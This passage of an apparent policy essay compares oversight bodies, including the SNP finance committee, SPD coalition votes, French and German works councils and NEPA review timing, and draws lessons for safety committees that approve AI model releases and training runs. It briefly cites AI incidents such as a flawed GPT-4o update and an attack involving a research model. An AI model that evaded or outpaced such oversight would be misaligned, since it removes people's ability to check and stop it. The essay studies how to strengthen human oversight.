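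Chapman did speak publicly when he resigned, three weeks after the election, writing that he had not received the support or financial information he needed to do his job. Kirsten Oswald, who chaired the NEC as the party's business convener, replied that treasurers had access to detailed financial information and that the NEC could ask for more, AOL reported. BBC's *SNP finance boss Douglas Chapman quits over 'lack of information'* reported that John Swinney, the deputy first minister, pointed to the NEC and the external auditors. Joanna Cherry, a member of parliament, left the NEC two days after Chapman, also over transparency. The leadership answered that no money had gone missing and that all of it went through independently audited accounts, according to AOL's *Sturgeon ‘not concerned about SNP finances’ after Cherry and Chapman quit roles*.

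The layers of checking described in these replies depended on each other. The NEC's members could trust the accounts because auditors had approved them, and the auditors worked partly from documents that Murrell supplied.

### What the criminal case established

Murrell pleaded guilty to embezzlement in May 2026. According to the statement of facts agreed by the prosecution and the defence, he took £400,310.65 between August 2010 and October 2022. Scotland's prosecution service, the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service, published the statement as *Narrative in HMA v Peter Tierney Murrell (CO24000279)* (2026). Almost half of the money went on two cars and the motorhome, which had been driven only four miles when police seized it.

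His methods were fairly simple. He controlled the party's main bank account, could record spending in the accounting software himself, and had the final say on all expenses claims, including his own. He entered two watches as "event merchandise" and a set of egg poachers as "Ethernet cabling". The account capped each payment at £30,000, so he paid most of the motorhome's price in four transfers on one day. A daily limit on payments to the same company would have stopped him, or at least forced him to ask someone.

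The auditors did notice some of the payments. When they asked about a £57,500 payment towards a Jaguar, Murrell claimed it was for staging at party events. He had altered the dealer's invoice to match. He also sent them an invoice for studio lights that the party had never bought.

The right to see the accounts would therefore not have been enough for the finance committee. Its members would have read "event merchandise" and perhaps thought that the party was spending too much on it. They needed records that Murrell could not edit, such as statements sent directly by the bank or invoice copies requested from the sellers. A safety committee that sees only management's summary of the test results is in a similar position.

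The committee was also late, through no fault of its members. Murrell had taken about £217,000 through the three vehicles and false expenses claims before 2021, so even an immediate investigation could only have limited the losses. He carried on for 19 months after the three members resigned. In Judiciary of Scotland's *Sentencing Statements* (2026), the judge, Lord Young, told Murrell that his authority had let him "circumvent the checks and balances that existed". He also noted that Murrell had stopped only because he was caught.

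The committee members' questions were about missing information, the budget and money raised for a second independence referendum. The agreed facts do not show that they had found the embezzlement. The police investigation also began with complaints about the referendum money. There were seven by July 2021, as OCCRP's *Scotland’s Ruling Party is Missing Hundreds of Thousands of Dollars* (2021) reported. Police came across Murrell's purchases while they were investigating. The agreed facts do not cover the referendum money, so his conviction does not establish what happened to it.

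The court also did not find that other leaders knew. The police asked prosecutors to look at the evidence on Sturgeon and on Colin Beattie, a former treasurer. According to COPFS's *Peter Murrell prosecution briefing* (2026), senior prosecutors decided that neither should face charges, and an independent lawyer reached the same conclusion. Material that is not in the agreed statement was never proved in court. A hearing on how much money to confiscate from Murrell is due on 7 December 2026, according to LBC's *Former SNP chief, Peter Murrell, has legal aid withdrawn by funding body*.

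### The auditors leave

In 2021 the SNP leadership had answered its critics by pointing to the external auditors. The auditors, Johnston Carmichael, reportedly gave notice in September 2022, but the public did not hear about it until April 2023. The Herald understood that the NEC had not been told either. According to Holyrood, Humza Yousaf, who succeeded Sturgeon as leader in March 2023, said he learned of it only after taking over.

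The firm said it left because of a review of its clients and resources, and there is no evidence that it left because it had found the embezzlement. It had signed the party's accounts for more than a decade, including those for 2021. Still, an oversight committee should be told when an auditor leaves during a police investigation, and a letter from the firm to every member of the NEC would have been enough.

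The firm that took over approved the 2022 accounts only with reservations. Holyrood's *SNP auditors highlight poor record keeping as party deficit widens to £800,000* reports that the firm drew attention to poor record keeping. The committee members had complained about missing records two years earlier, though they could not have known then how many of the existing records were false.

The party eventually changed its rules in April 2023, when the NEC agreed to several proposals for greater transparency. It is hard to credit the 2021 resignations for these changes, which followed the police investigation and Murrell's arrest. But the three committee members clearly did leave a dated, minuted warning, which made it much harder to claim later that nobody had raised concerns. In June 2026 Swinney, now first minister, told the Scottish Parliament that the party had "strong governance in place",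 according to *John Swinney urged to apologise to former SNP members* (Wilson, 2026). He apologised to party members but opposed a parliamentary inquiry, arguing that it would be an inquiry into the victim of the crime.

### How the SPD's members vote

The SPD asks its members to approve a coalition agreement after its leaders have negotiated it with the other parties. It first did this in 2013. The leaders present the agreement at a press conference and recommend it to the members, who can accept or reject it but not amend it. If a majority votes no, the party does not join the government. The result is binding if at least a fifth of members take part.

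| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders present the agreement | 7 February | 9 April |
| Party announces the result | 4 March | 30 April |
| Members entitled to vote | About 464,000 | About 358,000 |
| Turnout | 78% | 56% |
| Votes in favour | 66% | 85% |
| Votes in favour as a share of all members | About 52% | About 47% |

By the definition used for the other cases, SPD members learn of a coalition agreement after the commitment point. Their leaders have publicly agreed to the deal with their partners, and other countries are waiting for Germany to form a government. In 2018, Germany had gone more than four months without a new government when the agreement appeared. But the negotiators know from the start that the members will vote on the agreement, whereas neither Blair nor Murrell had to consider such a vote.

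### An expected veto

A right to refuse can change a decision before anyone uses it. Suppose negotiators can aim for one of two agreements. The first is worth 10 to them. The second gives the party's members more of what they want but is worth 8 to the negotiators, perhaps because they would have to give up something else for it. Failing to reach an agreement is worth 0.

Without a vote, they choose the first. If there is a vote, and they think the members have a 60% chance of accepting the first agreement and a 90% chance of accepting the second, then the first is worth 6 to them on average and the second 7.2. They will therefore negotiate for the second, and the members will probably approve it. The vote changes which agreement they negotiate, though someone who looked only at the result would think it had no effect.

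The effect depends on whether the negotiators believe the members might refuse. If a refusal would be so damaging that members would accept either agreement with a probability of 95%, the expected values are 9.5 and 7.6, and the negotiators go back to the first agreement. The SPD's members have approved every agreement put to them, but this could happen whether their veto is powerful or useless, so the evidence has to come from what the leaders did before the vote.

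The clearest example is from February 2018. Martin Schulz, the party's leader, had promised not to serve in a government led by Angela Merkel, the Christian Democratic chancellor. When the coalition agreement was finished, he announced he would become her foreign minister, and many members were furious. Two days later, before anyone had voted, he withdrew, saying that the debate about him was endangering the members' vote. Other senior Social Democrats were also pressing him, so the vote may not have been his only reason.

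The text of the agreement is weaker evidence. In January 2018 an SPD conference approved coalition talks by only 362 votes to 279, and asked for improvements on fixed-term jobs, differences between public and private health insurance, and the right of refugees to bring their families to Germany. The negotiators got something on each. They won real limits on fixed-term jobs, including a cap at larger employers on fixed-term contracts without a stated reason, but little more than an expert commission on health insurance. This is consistent with negotiators who needed to show members that they had listened, and who could tell Merkel that members would reject a worse offer.

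Some of the improvements may be due to the conference vote rather than the members' later vote, however, because the delegates had given their instructions before the main negotiations began. The two votes probably worked together, with the delegates telling the leaders what they wanted and the members' vote giving the leaders a reason to take it seriously.

The SPD also obtained the finance, foreign and labour ministries in 2018, after winning only about a fifth of the vote. Merkel said that giving up the finance ministry was painful. The members' vote may have given the SPD more bargaining power, since Merkel needed the members' approval too. But her talks with two other parties had collapsed in November 2017, leaving her few alternatives, so the SPD would have been in a strong position even if its leaders could have signed without a members' vote.

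There is less evidence for 2025. The party again secured the finance ministry after a poor election result, but Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democratic leader, had ruled out governing with the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and needed the SPD for a majority. No party conference had set conditions for the talks this time. The high share of votes in favour could mean the negotiators had judged members' wishes well, or that members saw no acceptable alternative.

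### Only yes or no

Critics of such votes argue that members have very little choice. In 2018, members had to accept or reject the 177-page agreement as a whole, even if they liked its pension plans and disliked its refugee policy. Rejecting it might have led to a new election at a time when one poll put the SPD behind the AfD. The leaders who recommended a yes vote had also written the question and controlled most of the party's official communication.

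This is a good argument against treating the 66% as approval of everything in the agreement, but a less convincing one that the vote had no effect. A third of those voting rejected the agreement, and the party's youth wing had campaigned hard against it. More than 24,000 people had joined the party in time to vote, some of them to stop the coalition. The leaders could not be sure of winning, and Schulz's decision to give up a ministry suggests that they had doubts.

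The consequences of refusing also limit what SPD members can achieve. They can probably make negotiators drop an unpopular minister or fight for a few popular demands, but they are unlikely to get a fundamentally different coalition. An approval right over an AI release would have the same weakness if the committee could only accept the finished product or cancel it. Engineers might add a safeguard they expected the committee to insist on, but they would have less reason to reconsider the whole model if they thought the committee would never dare to refuse it. The committee could make its threat of refusal more credible by stating, before the project begins, which test results would lead it to vote no.

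## Works councils and the right to be consulted before new technology is introduced

In France and Germany, employees have a right to be involved before their employer introduces certain kinds of technology. They exercise it through a works council, a body that employees elect and that has statutory rights. A French council can delay new technology until it has given its opinion, but it cannot block it. A German council can block a technical system able to monitor employees, though a conciliation board can overrule the council. French courts have suspended several AI tools that staff were already using. A Hamburg court let a company's employees use ChatGPT without the council's consent.

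### How consultation works in France

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council before they introduce new technology. The employer gives the council precise written information, the council gives an opinion, and the employer has to explain how it responded. According to the law firm Ogletree, the employer can go ahead with the project even if the council opposes it.

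The council has a fixed period to give its opinion. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* warns employers to expect a delay of one month, or two if the council calls in an expert. If the council has not responded by then, the law treats this as a negative opinion and the employer can proceed. Members who lack information can ask a court to order the missing documents. The period keeps running after they apply, but the judge can extend it if they applied before it ended.

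Suppose a company wants its staff to start using a new tool on 1 June. If it informs the council on 1 March and the members appoint an expert, the consultation ends by 1 May and the launch can go ahead on time. If it waits until 25 May to inform the council, it may have to postpone the launch until 25 July. Late notice therefore delays the employer's own project, whereas at OpenAI and Axon it reduced the time reviewers had and left management's plans unchanged.

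Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), a ruling on the public broadcaster France Télévisions, summarises French case law on when the duty begins. The employer must consult the council before management makes a decision that commits the company and is definite enough to affect how it operates. Such a decision triggers the duty even if its details are still open, as long as discussing them later could not reopen it. This test is close to a legal definition of the commitment point. If a project is decided in stages, the employer must consult before each decision.

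France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held in *Arrêt n° 1222 F-B* (2024) that an employer that skips a mandatory consultation acts in a manifestly unlawful way. The main remedy is time to review the project. A judge in urgent proceedings can order the consultation and suspend the project until it has taken place. The council in that case had won an order for a consultation but no damages, and the court upheld both decisions.

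### The Nanterre order of February 2025

In January 2024 a company told its works council that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The council repeatedly asked for a consultation, but the company replied that it only had to inform the members. According to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, the council sued on 17 June, and the company opened a consultation on 26 September. But staff were already using the tools, so the council went back to court on 19 November to have the tools suspended.

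The Nanterre court decided on 14 February 2025 that the company's pilot was a first implementation of the tools, and that the company should have waited for the council's opinion. The company had argued that it was only testing the tools and had not deployed them. An employer often can't say how a tool will change people's work until some of them have tried it, and the court accepted that a company may need a simple experiment before it can present a developed project. But this pilot had already lasted several months. Everyone who reported to the chief operating officer had access to a program called Finovox, and the company had trained the whole communications department to use Synthesia, which generates videos.

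The company also argued that the two-month period had run out, so the council's silence counted as a negative opinion. According to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), the judge rejected this because the consultation was still open on the day the council applied to the court. The council applied about a week before the period ended, and it might have lost the case if it had spent that week writing to management again.

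The court suspended the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for each violation, and awarded the council €5,000 in damages. Ogletree reports that the penalty could run for 90 days, while Semaine sociale Lamy gives 900 days. If the limit was 90 days, the company would owe at most €90,000 in penalties for one continuing violation.

The order came 13 months after the company had presented its plans. A consultation that began in January 2024 would have ended by the end of March, even with an expert. The company lost more time by resisting than it would have by consulting, although its staff could use the tools for much of that period.

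The court seems to have given heavy weight to the number of employees involved, but this is an imperfect test, because a company could sign a three-year contract for a tool and then run a "pilot" with a dozen people. In January 2024 a Paris judge had applied a better test in a case about software that recorded the time staff spent on each task, asking whether the company had already decided to introduce such a system. It had, so the trial was a step in carrying out that decision and required a consultation, Semaine sociale Lamy reports.

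### Later rulings, for and against the councils

| Date | Court | Technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2025 | Créteil | Generative AI at two trade press companies | Suspended |
| 2 September 2025 | Paris | A platform for using generative AI at France Télévisions | Suspended |
| 2 September 2025 | Paris | A new version of the same broadcaster's personnel chatbot | No consultation needed |
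| 29 January 2026 | Nanterre | Two tools for managing staff skills at the software company CS Group | Suspended |
| 10 February 2026 | Paris | A four-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot 365 | No consultation needed |
| 21 May 2026 | Paris Court of Appeal | AI tools at a specialist media company | Suspended |

According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, the Créteil court said it could not seriously be disputed that AI is a new technology. If that alone were enough to require consultation, almost every AI tool would need one. In the other cases, the judges looked more closely at what the tools would change for employees.

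France Télévisions set up its platform, MedIAGen, because staff were already logging on to outside AI services from work computers and it wanted to protect its data. The company argued that employees were free to ignore the platform. But about 800 of them had been using it since spring 2024 without any consultation, and the company's own documents listed operational efficiency as an aim. The judge suspended the platform's deployment because the council's opinion could still inform the final decision on whether to offer it to everyone.

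The same judge rejected the claim about the chatbot, which answered questions about matters such as employees' rights. The council had given an opinion on the first version in 2022. The second version ran on a large language model, but the judge found that it mainly added topics and documents. That finding seems generous to the employer, since a language model can invent plausible answers, and the council feared that wrong answers might lead employees to give up their rights. The judge noted that the old version had also answered only about 85% of questions correctly.

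The supplier had stopped maintaining the old version on 28 February 2025, just before the new one went into use, and France Télévisions also argued that it therefore could not suspend the new version. The judge did not need to address this argument. If reviewers hear about an upgrade only after the old version is gone, there may be no earlier version to return to.

*Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026) required a consultation at CS Group, although it accepts that the old software already used AI and that the new tools did little more. The judge required this because only two business units had used the old software, whereas the new tools would cover all employees and feed into their annual reviews. Management had raised the subject on 17 September 2025, and a two-month consultation starting that day would have ended ten days after the old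 licence expired on 7 November. CS Group put the rollout on hold while it waited for the ruling, so the lawsuit delayed the project before any judge had ordered a delay.

The council lost the Copilot case mainly because the company had not yet decided to adopt the tool. The trial was short and voluntary, and the judge found the alleged health risks hypothetical. The council had argued that Copilot was a major change to working conditions. In *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*, CMS says the council would also have lost under the rule about new technology, but the France Télévisions judge had read that rule more broadly and required only a possible effect on workers. CMS concedes that a council could demand a consultation if such a trial went on too long and risked deciding in advance whether the company would adopt the tool.

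The Court of Appeal's judgment carries more weight than the first-instance orders. According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), the court held that a technology counts as new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere. It made no difference that some employees had already used AI on their own initiative.

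### Germany's veto and the Hamburg ruling

German works councils have a stronger right, though it covers a narrower range of technology. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act requires the council's agreement before an employer introduces or uses technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts have long read this to cover any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Ordinary office software can therefore qualify if it records who did what and when.

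If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a labour court appoints a neutral chair if the sides cannot agree on one. The chair votes only in a second round, held if the first produces no majority. The board's decision then takes the place of an agreement. For example, the board might allow the software on condition that managers do not use its records to judge individual employees. The employer pays the board's costs, which gives it another reason to settle.

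These rights depend on whether the rule covers the system. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe a dispute at a global manufacturer of medical technology, whose works council asked the Hamburg labour court to prohibit staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) reports that the employer had encouraged voluntary use and sent out guidelines and a manual. Employees used private accounts at their own expense.

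The court rejected the application on 16 January 2024. According to Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz*, it saw no risk of surveillance because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a web browser. It also found that the council's rights over workplace conduct and health protection did not apply. But Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) describes the ruling as covering employers that provide no AI system of their own. If the company had bought licences and could see the accounts' records, the council would have had a much better case for vetoing the chatbot.

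This result is sensible if the only worry is that managers will monitor their staff. For other risks it may be backwards, because a company has less control over confidential information that employees type into private accounts. France Télévisions built MedIAGen for that reason, and then had to consult its works council about it. The media company in the French appeal had also left staff to use tools such as ChatGPT under an IT policy, but the test in French law is whether a technology is new and may affect employees, not whether it can monitor them. A safety committee's right to review "releases" similarly depends on how "release" is defined, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

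### A fixed delay or a negotiated agreement

| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | New technology that may affect employees | Systems able to monitor employees |
| Council's power | To give an opinion before the employer goes ahead | To agree or refuse |
| Time limit | One month, or two with an expert | No fixed limit |
| If they disagree | The employer decides | The conciliation board decides |

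A French employer can usually work out in advance the longest that consultation could delay a new tool, and plan for it. An employer that has already decided can hold two months of meetings and then introduce the tool unchanged. The council gets time and information, and perhaps an expert's report that embarrasses management, but it has no formal way to make the employer grant concessions.

A German employer has to offer the council something or persuade the board. If it expects the board to take three months and approve the software with some restrictions, it should be willing to accept those restrictions at once, along with any further concession it would prefer to the delay. A council might exploit this by demanding something unrelated to the software, though the employer can limit such demands by going to the board. The employer still cannot be sure how long an agreement will take.

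Court cases are poor evidence of how often councils delay or change projects, because they involve only the disputes the parties failed to settle. The French orders also came before the consultations they required, so they can't show whether employers changed their tools afterwards. Much of the commentary comes from law firms advising employers, which warn about delay and about uncertainty over how small a test must be to avoid consultation. CMS reports, however, that councils are less inclined to demand a formal consultation during a test if they were informed before it began. It also reports that some recent collective agreements provide for this early notice, which suggests that some employers prefer it to a dispute.

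A project can continue after a suspension, as happened at the trade press group Infopro Digital. SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement in support of the councils, identifies two of the group's companies, Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, as the employers in the Créteil case of July 2025. In 2026 the group still intended to use AI and planned to cut 19 sub-editing jobs because of it. Its journalists went on strike. AFP's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* reports that in September the Créteil court suspended the eight cuts planned at Gisi until the company had carried out complete tests. The company said it would test the system by producing full issues. This changed the project, but it took a strike and another lawsuit, and the court based its decision on the risk to employees' health, not on a missed consultation.

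### Employees' interests and the courts

Works councils would be poorly placed to judge whether an AI model is safe for the public. The French labour code requires them to make sure that management takes employees' interests into account. A council could object to a tool that ranks staff, but it would have little basis for objecting to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but did not change employees' jobs. Its members might favour a quick release if their jobs depended on the revenue.

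Works councils' rights are also effective because a court can enforce them. A French council can sue in its own name, and management cannot replace its members, because employees elect them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has neither advantage. The Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right of approval, but nobody has yet tested in court how quickly that could stop a launch.

Even a works council may wait a long time for a ruling. The CS Group council sued on 21 November 2025 and won ten weeks later, which is fairly quick for a court but longer than the gap of less than two months that OpenAI had planned between GPT-6 Astra and its next version. The penalties are also small. CS Group risked at most €45,000 for ignoring the suspension, which a large AI developer would hardly notice. Criminal law would be a greater risk for a company that defied the order, since Ogletree notes that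 failing to consult a works council can be an offence in France.

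## What the cases share, and which rights would change outcomes

The review bodies in the twelve cases below range from OpenAI's own testers to the members of a German political party. They learned of important decisions at different times and had different powers.

| Case and review body | When it heard | Power it held | What it did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022: Deployment Safety Board | Gave no clearance before the test | Review, perhaps approval | Nothing on record | Nothing |
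| GPT-4o update, 2025: OpenAI's testers | Before launch | Advisory | Reported that the model felt slightly off | Nothing until users complained |
| Two OpenAI models, by May 2026: Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Before launch | Delay, perhaps approval | Asked for delays | Nobody pushed back, by its chair's account |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026: SSC | Unknown | Approval right covering development, on paper | Oversaw the inquiry afterwards | Nothing before the attack |
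| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: Anthropic's internal reviewers | Before staff used it as an agent | Unpublished | Tested it for 24 hours | No known change |
| Armed drones, 2022: Axon's ethics board | About two days before the announcement | Advisory | Objected, then nine members resigned | Axon paused the project |
| Challenger, 1986: NASA's safety staff | Not at all | No seat in the discussion | Nothing | Nothing |
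| Discovery, 2006: NASA's chief engineer and head of safety | Two weeks before the planned launch | A vote that the Administrator could override | Voted no | He explained his decision publicly and kept the date |
| Labour's loans, 2005: party treasurer | After the party had spent the money | None over these loans | Announced that he had not known | Officers gained oversight of later loans |
| SNP budget, 2021: finance committee | After the financial year had begun | Advisory in practice | Refused the budget, then three members resigned | Nothing at the time |
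| SPD coalition, 2018: party members | After the leaders had agreed | Approval | Voted yes | The leader gave up a ministry before the vote |
| AI tools at a French company, 2024–25: works council | Early, but without a consultation until staff were using the tools | Suspensive, through a court | Sued | The court suspended the tools |

Leaders mostly changed course when ignoring the review body would have had bad consequences for them, such as a lost vote, a court order or nine public resignations. Early notice alone does not explain which bodies succeeded. OpenAI's testers and NASA's two officials gave their opinions in good time, but both launches went ahead. The SPD's members saw the coalition agreement only when it was finished, yet they probably influenced who would serve in the government.

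The cases also differ in ways that have little to do with anyone's rights. A power to reverse decisions would have helped with the GPT-4o update but not with Challenger after lift-off. The French council could go to court, while the SNP's finance committee could only appeal to the party that was ignoring it. Axon's board members resigned publicly, but the three from the SNP's committee kept quiet for five years. No two cases differ in only one of these respects, so we can't tell from them how much difference any single right makes.

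The cases are also a biased sample, so the table does not show that committees usually fail. A director may persuade managers to delay a launch by two months just by asking a question, and nobody outside the company will hear about it. Failures lead to commissions of inquiry and trials, which produce thousands of pages of evidence. We know about the SSC's two requests for delay only because a lawyer asked its chair about them under oath.

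### How an announcement changes the answer

An invented example shows why late notice matters even to members with a full right to refuse. A new model has a 10% chance of causing harm that would cost the public $500 million, so the expected harm is $50 million. Blocking the release would prevent all of it. Before the company announces a launch date, blocking costs it $20 million in delayed sales and extra work, which is less than the expected harm. After the announcement, customers have made plans and partners want compensation, so blocking costs the company $80 million, which is more than the expected harm.

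| | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from release | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost of blocking | $20 million | $80 million |
| A committee that weighs all costs | Blocks | Clears |
| A committee that weighs only safety | Blocks | Blocks |

A committee that weighs all costs blocks the model before the date is announced and clears it afterward on the same evidence. Clearing it then is the right decision by the members' own standard, not a sign of weakness or carelessness. Before the announcement, they would block any model with more than a 4% chance of causing the harm (20 ÷ 500). After it, they would accept up to 16% (80 ÷ 500), four times as much risk.

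The extra $60 million doesn't affect the decision of a committee that weighs only safety. OpenAI's agreement with California roughly requires this of directors, since it forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. But such a committee needs a limit on expected harm fixed in advance, for example $25 million. Without one, it would have to block every model that carried any risk.

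The developer's best timing also depends on how it expects the committee to respond. If it expects the members to weigh all costs, it does better to announce the model before asking them, because they will then clear it. If it expects a 50% chance of refusal no matter when it asks, its expected loss is 0.5 × $80 million = $40 million if it asks late and 0.5 × $20 million = $10 million if it asks early. Asking early is then worthwhile as long as the extra work costs less than $30 million.

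This incentive disappears if the members become much less willing to refuse after an announcement. If the chance of a late refusal falls to 10%, the expected loss from asking late is only $8 million, and the developer would rather wait even if early consultation were free. A late block costs four times as much as an early one, so for the incentive to hold, the members must be at least a quarter as likely to refuse late as early. The calculation leaves out any harm the developer would have to pay for, which would give it another reason to want an early review.

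### Notice before the company commits itself

A committee needs to hear about a decision before the commitment point, so the rule has to define that point in a way managers can't easily reinterpret. American environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, but leaves them free to go ahead afterwards. *Judicial Review and Environmental Analysis Under NEPA* (Snowden, 2011) argues that courts must be able to check compliance before an agency makes major decisions or invests enough to compromise the review.

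In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave a test for when a review comes too late. The Makah, a tribe in Washington state, had stopped hunting gray whales in the 1920s and wanted to start again. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract promising to ask the International Whaling Commission for a quota on the tribe's behalf. NOAA published a draft environmental assessment only in August 1997, after opponents of whaling had complained. On 13 October it signed a second contract with the tribe, and four days later it issued the final assessment, which found no significant impact. The Commission met the next day and approved a quota.

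Two of the three judges held that the assessment came too late. An agency must finish its review before any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and they found that NOAA had made that commitment with the contract of March 1996. They thought the promise had probably slanted the assessment, because a finding of serious harm could have put the government in breach of contract. Under the ruling, NOAA could have considered the proposal and even favoured it before the review, as long as it had not bound itself.

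Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented, arguing that nothing irreversible had happened in 1996, because the Commission might refuse the quota and the agency still had to issue regulations before anyone could hunt whales. He also objected that the majority had set the assessment aside without identifying any error in it. He warned that if courts punished officials for showing a preference, officials would keep their preferences out of the written record.

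Under Kleinfeld's test, an AI developer could announce a date, sign up customers and still claim to have consulted its committee in time, because the committee could legally refuse until the last minute. The majority's test better reflects the pressure on committees, since each promise makes refusal harder. But Kleinfeld's warning applies to companies too. If only a signed contract triggers the duty to notify, a sales director can avoid it by making the promise informally. Notice should therefore be due when managers first set a target date, when a partner starts building on the model or when anyone promises it to a customer, whichever comes first.

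The majority also pointed out that NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the review. AI companies could easily do the same. If a contract to supply a model in March is "subject to the safety committee's approval", the members are much freer to withhold that approval in February.

Managers may answer that they have nothing to show the committee until the tests are finished. Snowden rejects the same excuse from agencies, arguing that they must not use hard-to-obtain data or uncertain effects as a reason to delay a review. A notice can be a single page giving the planned date, the remaining tests and the name of the person in charge.

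### Evidence, staff and enough time

Early notice does little to help committee members who see only what managers choose to send them. The SNP's chief executive could edit the records his finance committee depended on, and OpenAI's directors had to rely on Sam Altman to tell them what another board had approved. A committee should get test results directly from the people who ran the tests and be able to question them without their managers in the room.

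A company could comply by sending ten thousand pages the night before a meeting, so the committee needs two or three staff of its own who know which pages matter. A workplace where everyone understands that talking to the committee is bad for their career is a much harder problem. A direct channel to the members helps, but employees will use it only if they have seen colleagues do so without suffering for it.

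Members also need time with the complete file. California's agreement with OpenAI has a suitable rule for corporate changes, under which an incomplete notice does not start the 21-day period. For a model, a shorter period could begin when the committee has the results for the final version. With a 14-day review, a file completed on 20 March would allow a release on 3 April. If the engineers then retrained the model and new results arrived on 5 April, the earliest release date would be 19 April. OpenAI's safety testers had about a week for GPT-4o in 2024, and such a rule would have delayed the launch instead of shortening their testing.

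Managers could abuse the rule by calling a file complete with too little in it, and a hostile committee could do so by always finding something missing. The two sides can limit this by agreeing on the required tests before training ends and setting a deadline, perhaps five days, for members to name any gaps.

### No launch without a recorded yes

If a release requires recorded approval, it can't go ahead because nobody objected or because of a rumour that somebody approved it. With such a record, Mira Murati could have checked whether the lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review. The SPD's experience suggests that requiring approval can also change what people propose.

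The easiest way to avoid the rule is to claim that a release is too small to count. A company might call it a preview, a trial or a routine update, and sometimes it will be right. Committee members who had to vote on every change would soon stop reading the details, so they could exempt some classes of updates in advance, such as those that barely change the results of the main capability tests. Those tests would not have caught the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which scored well on OpenAI's evaluations, so an exemption should also lapse when testers report that something is wrong. A company should not need the committee's approval to withdraw a model or repair a security flaw.

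A right limited to releases would still not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The committee should also have to approve the largest training runs, a model's first wide use by staff, and any restart after a security incident.

Existing rules may already cover some internal use of models. Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. In a dispute, a company's lawyers would presumably argue for the narrower reading, so a committee's charter should state that deployment includes internal use. Stix and colleagues also recommend that developers write a system card, the safety document normally published at release,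 before they deploy a model internally. If committee members had to receive this card before staff got access to the model, they would know that the model existed.

Managers could still divide one large training run into several small ones, or describe a restart as the continuation of an approved test. The charter should therefore count the total computing power that goes into a model, and treat a restart after an incident as a new decision.

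### Overrides and dismissals

Most companies will want someone to be able to overrule the committee, and there is a case for allowing it, since members can be wrong or unreasonable. But that person should have to write down the reasons and send them, with the objection, to somebody outside the company. In 2006 two NASA officials wrote their objections on Discovery's flight certificate, and the Administrator had to explain in public why he was flying anyway. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that Sweden does something similar with legislation. Senior judges publish an opinion on whether a proposed law is sound, so everyone can see when Parliament ignores it.

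The document could go to a state attorney general or to the outside assessors who now work inside some developers. It could remain confidential if it described a dangerous weakness. Even then, executives would have to consider how their reasons would read to an investigator a year later.

An executive can avoid a formal override by persuading the objectors to withdraw. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA's contractor changed its advice under pressure, and its final fax recommended launching. A record of final votes would have shown complete agreement. The document should therefore include objections that members later dropped, with their reasons for dropping them.

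Members will also hesitate to object if the people they are criticising can dismiss them. Works councils are safe from this, but Axon could replace its critics with a new council led by one of its own executives. Fixed terms would help. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three-year terms, with removal only by a majority of the other members, for an outside body that would judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems. These protections would make it equally hard for the company to remove a lazy or incompetent member.

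A company that cannot dismiss a committee's members can still cut the committee's budget or dissolve it, so the charter and budget need the same protection as the members. Staff reviewers are even more exposed, because a company can stop promoting them without dismissing them.

A developer willing to adopt only two of these rights should probably start with the recorded yes and the coverage of training. Together they force managers to come to the committee at every important step, which gives members some bargaining power to ask for the other rights. If the company won't give up the final decision, the next best choice is direct access to evidence and the written override. Neither can stop a launch, but an executive who goes ahead will have to do so knowingly and leave a record.

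### Decision records, a supervisor and two clocks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while this can still change the outcome. A company that claims to have such control should be able to name the person responsible for the decision and provide the date the arrangement began, a number that others can measure, and an example of a stop that someone has used or tested. An admission that nobody has tested it would also count.

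By this standard, OpenAI can answer fairly well for its SSC. The committee has a named chair, its authority dates from September 2024, and it has formally requested a delay twice. Whether those requests count as a test of its power to impose a delay depends on what would have happened if management had refused.

The paper first proposes a record of every consequential decision, written before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company could still reverse the decision. It would also cover earlier choices, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. The public would see a summary naming the decision owner, but the names of junior objectors would stay confidential.

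This is the most practical of the three ideas because a company can start next week without asking its competitors. It would have helped in June 2026, when OpenAI's responders let an evaluation continue after a warning, because someone would have had to write down why. But a record does not stop anything, and people can fill it in afterwards to make it look as if they had listened. The authors acknowledge both problems. They also want a serious failure to trigger a public review that judges the decision by what people knew at the time, so that people can still defend a careful decision that turned out badly.

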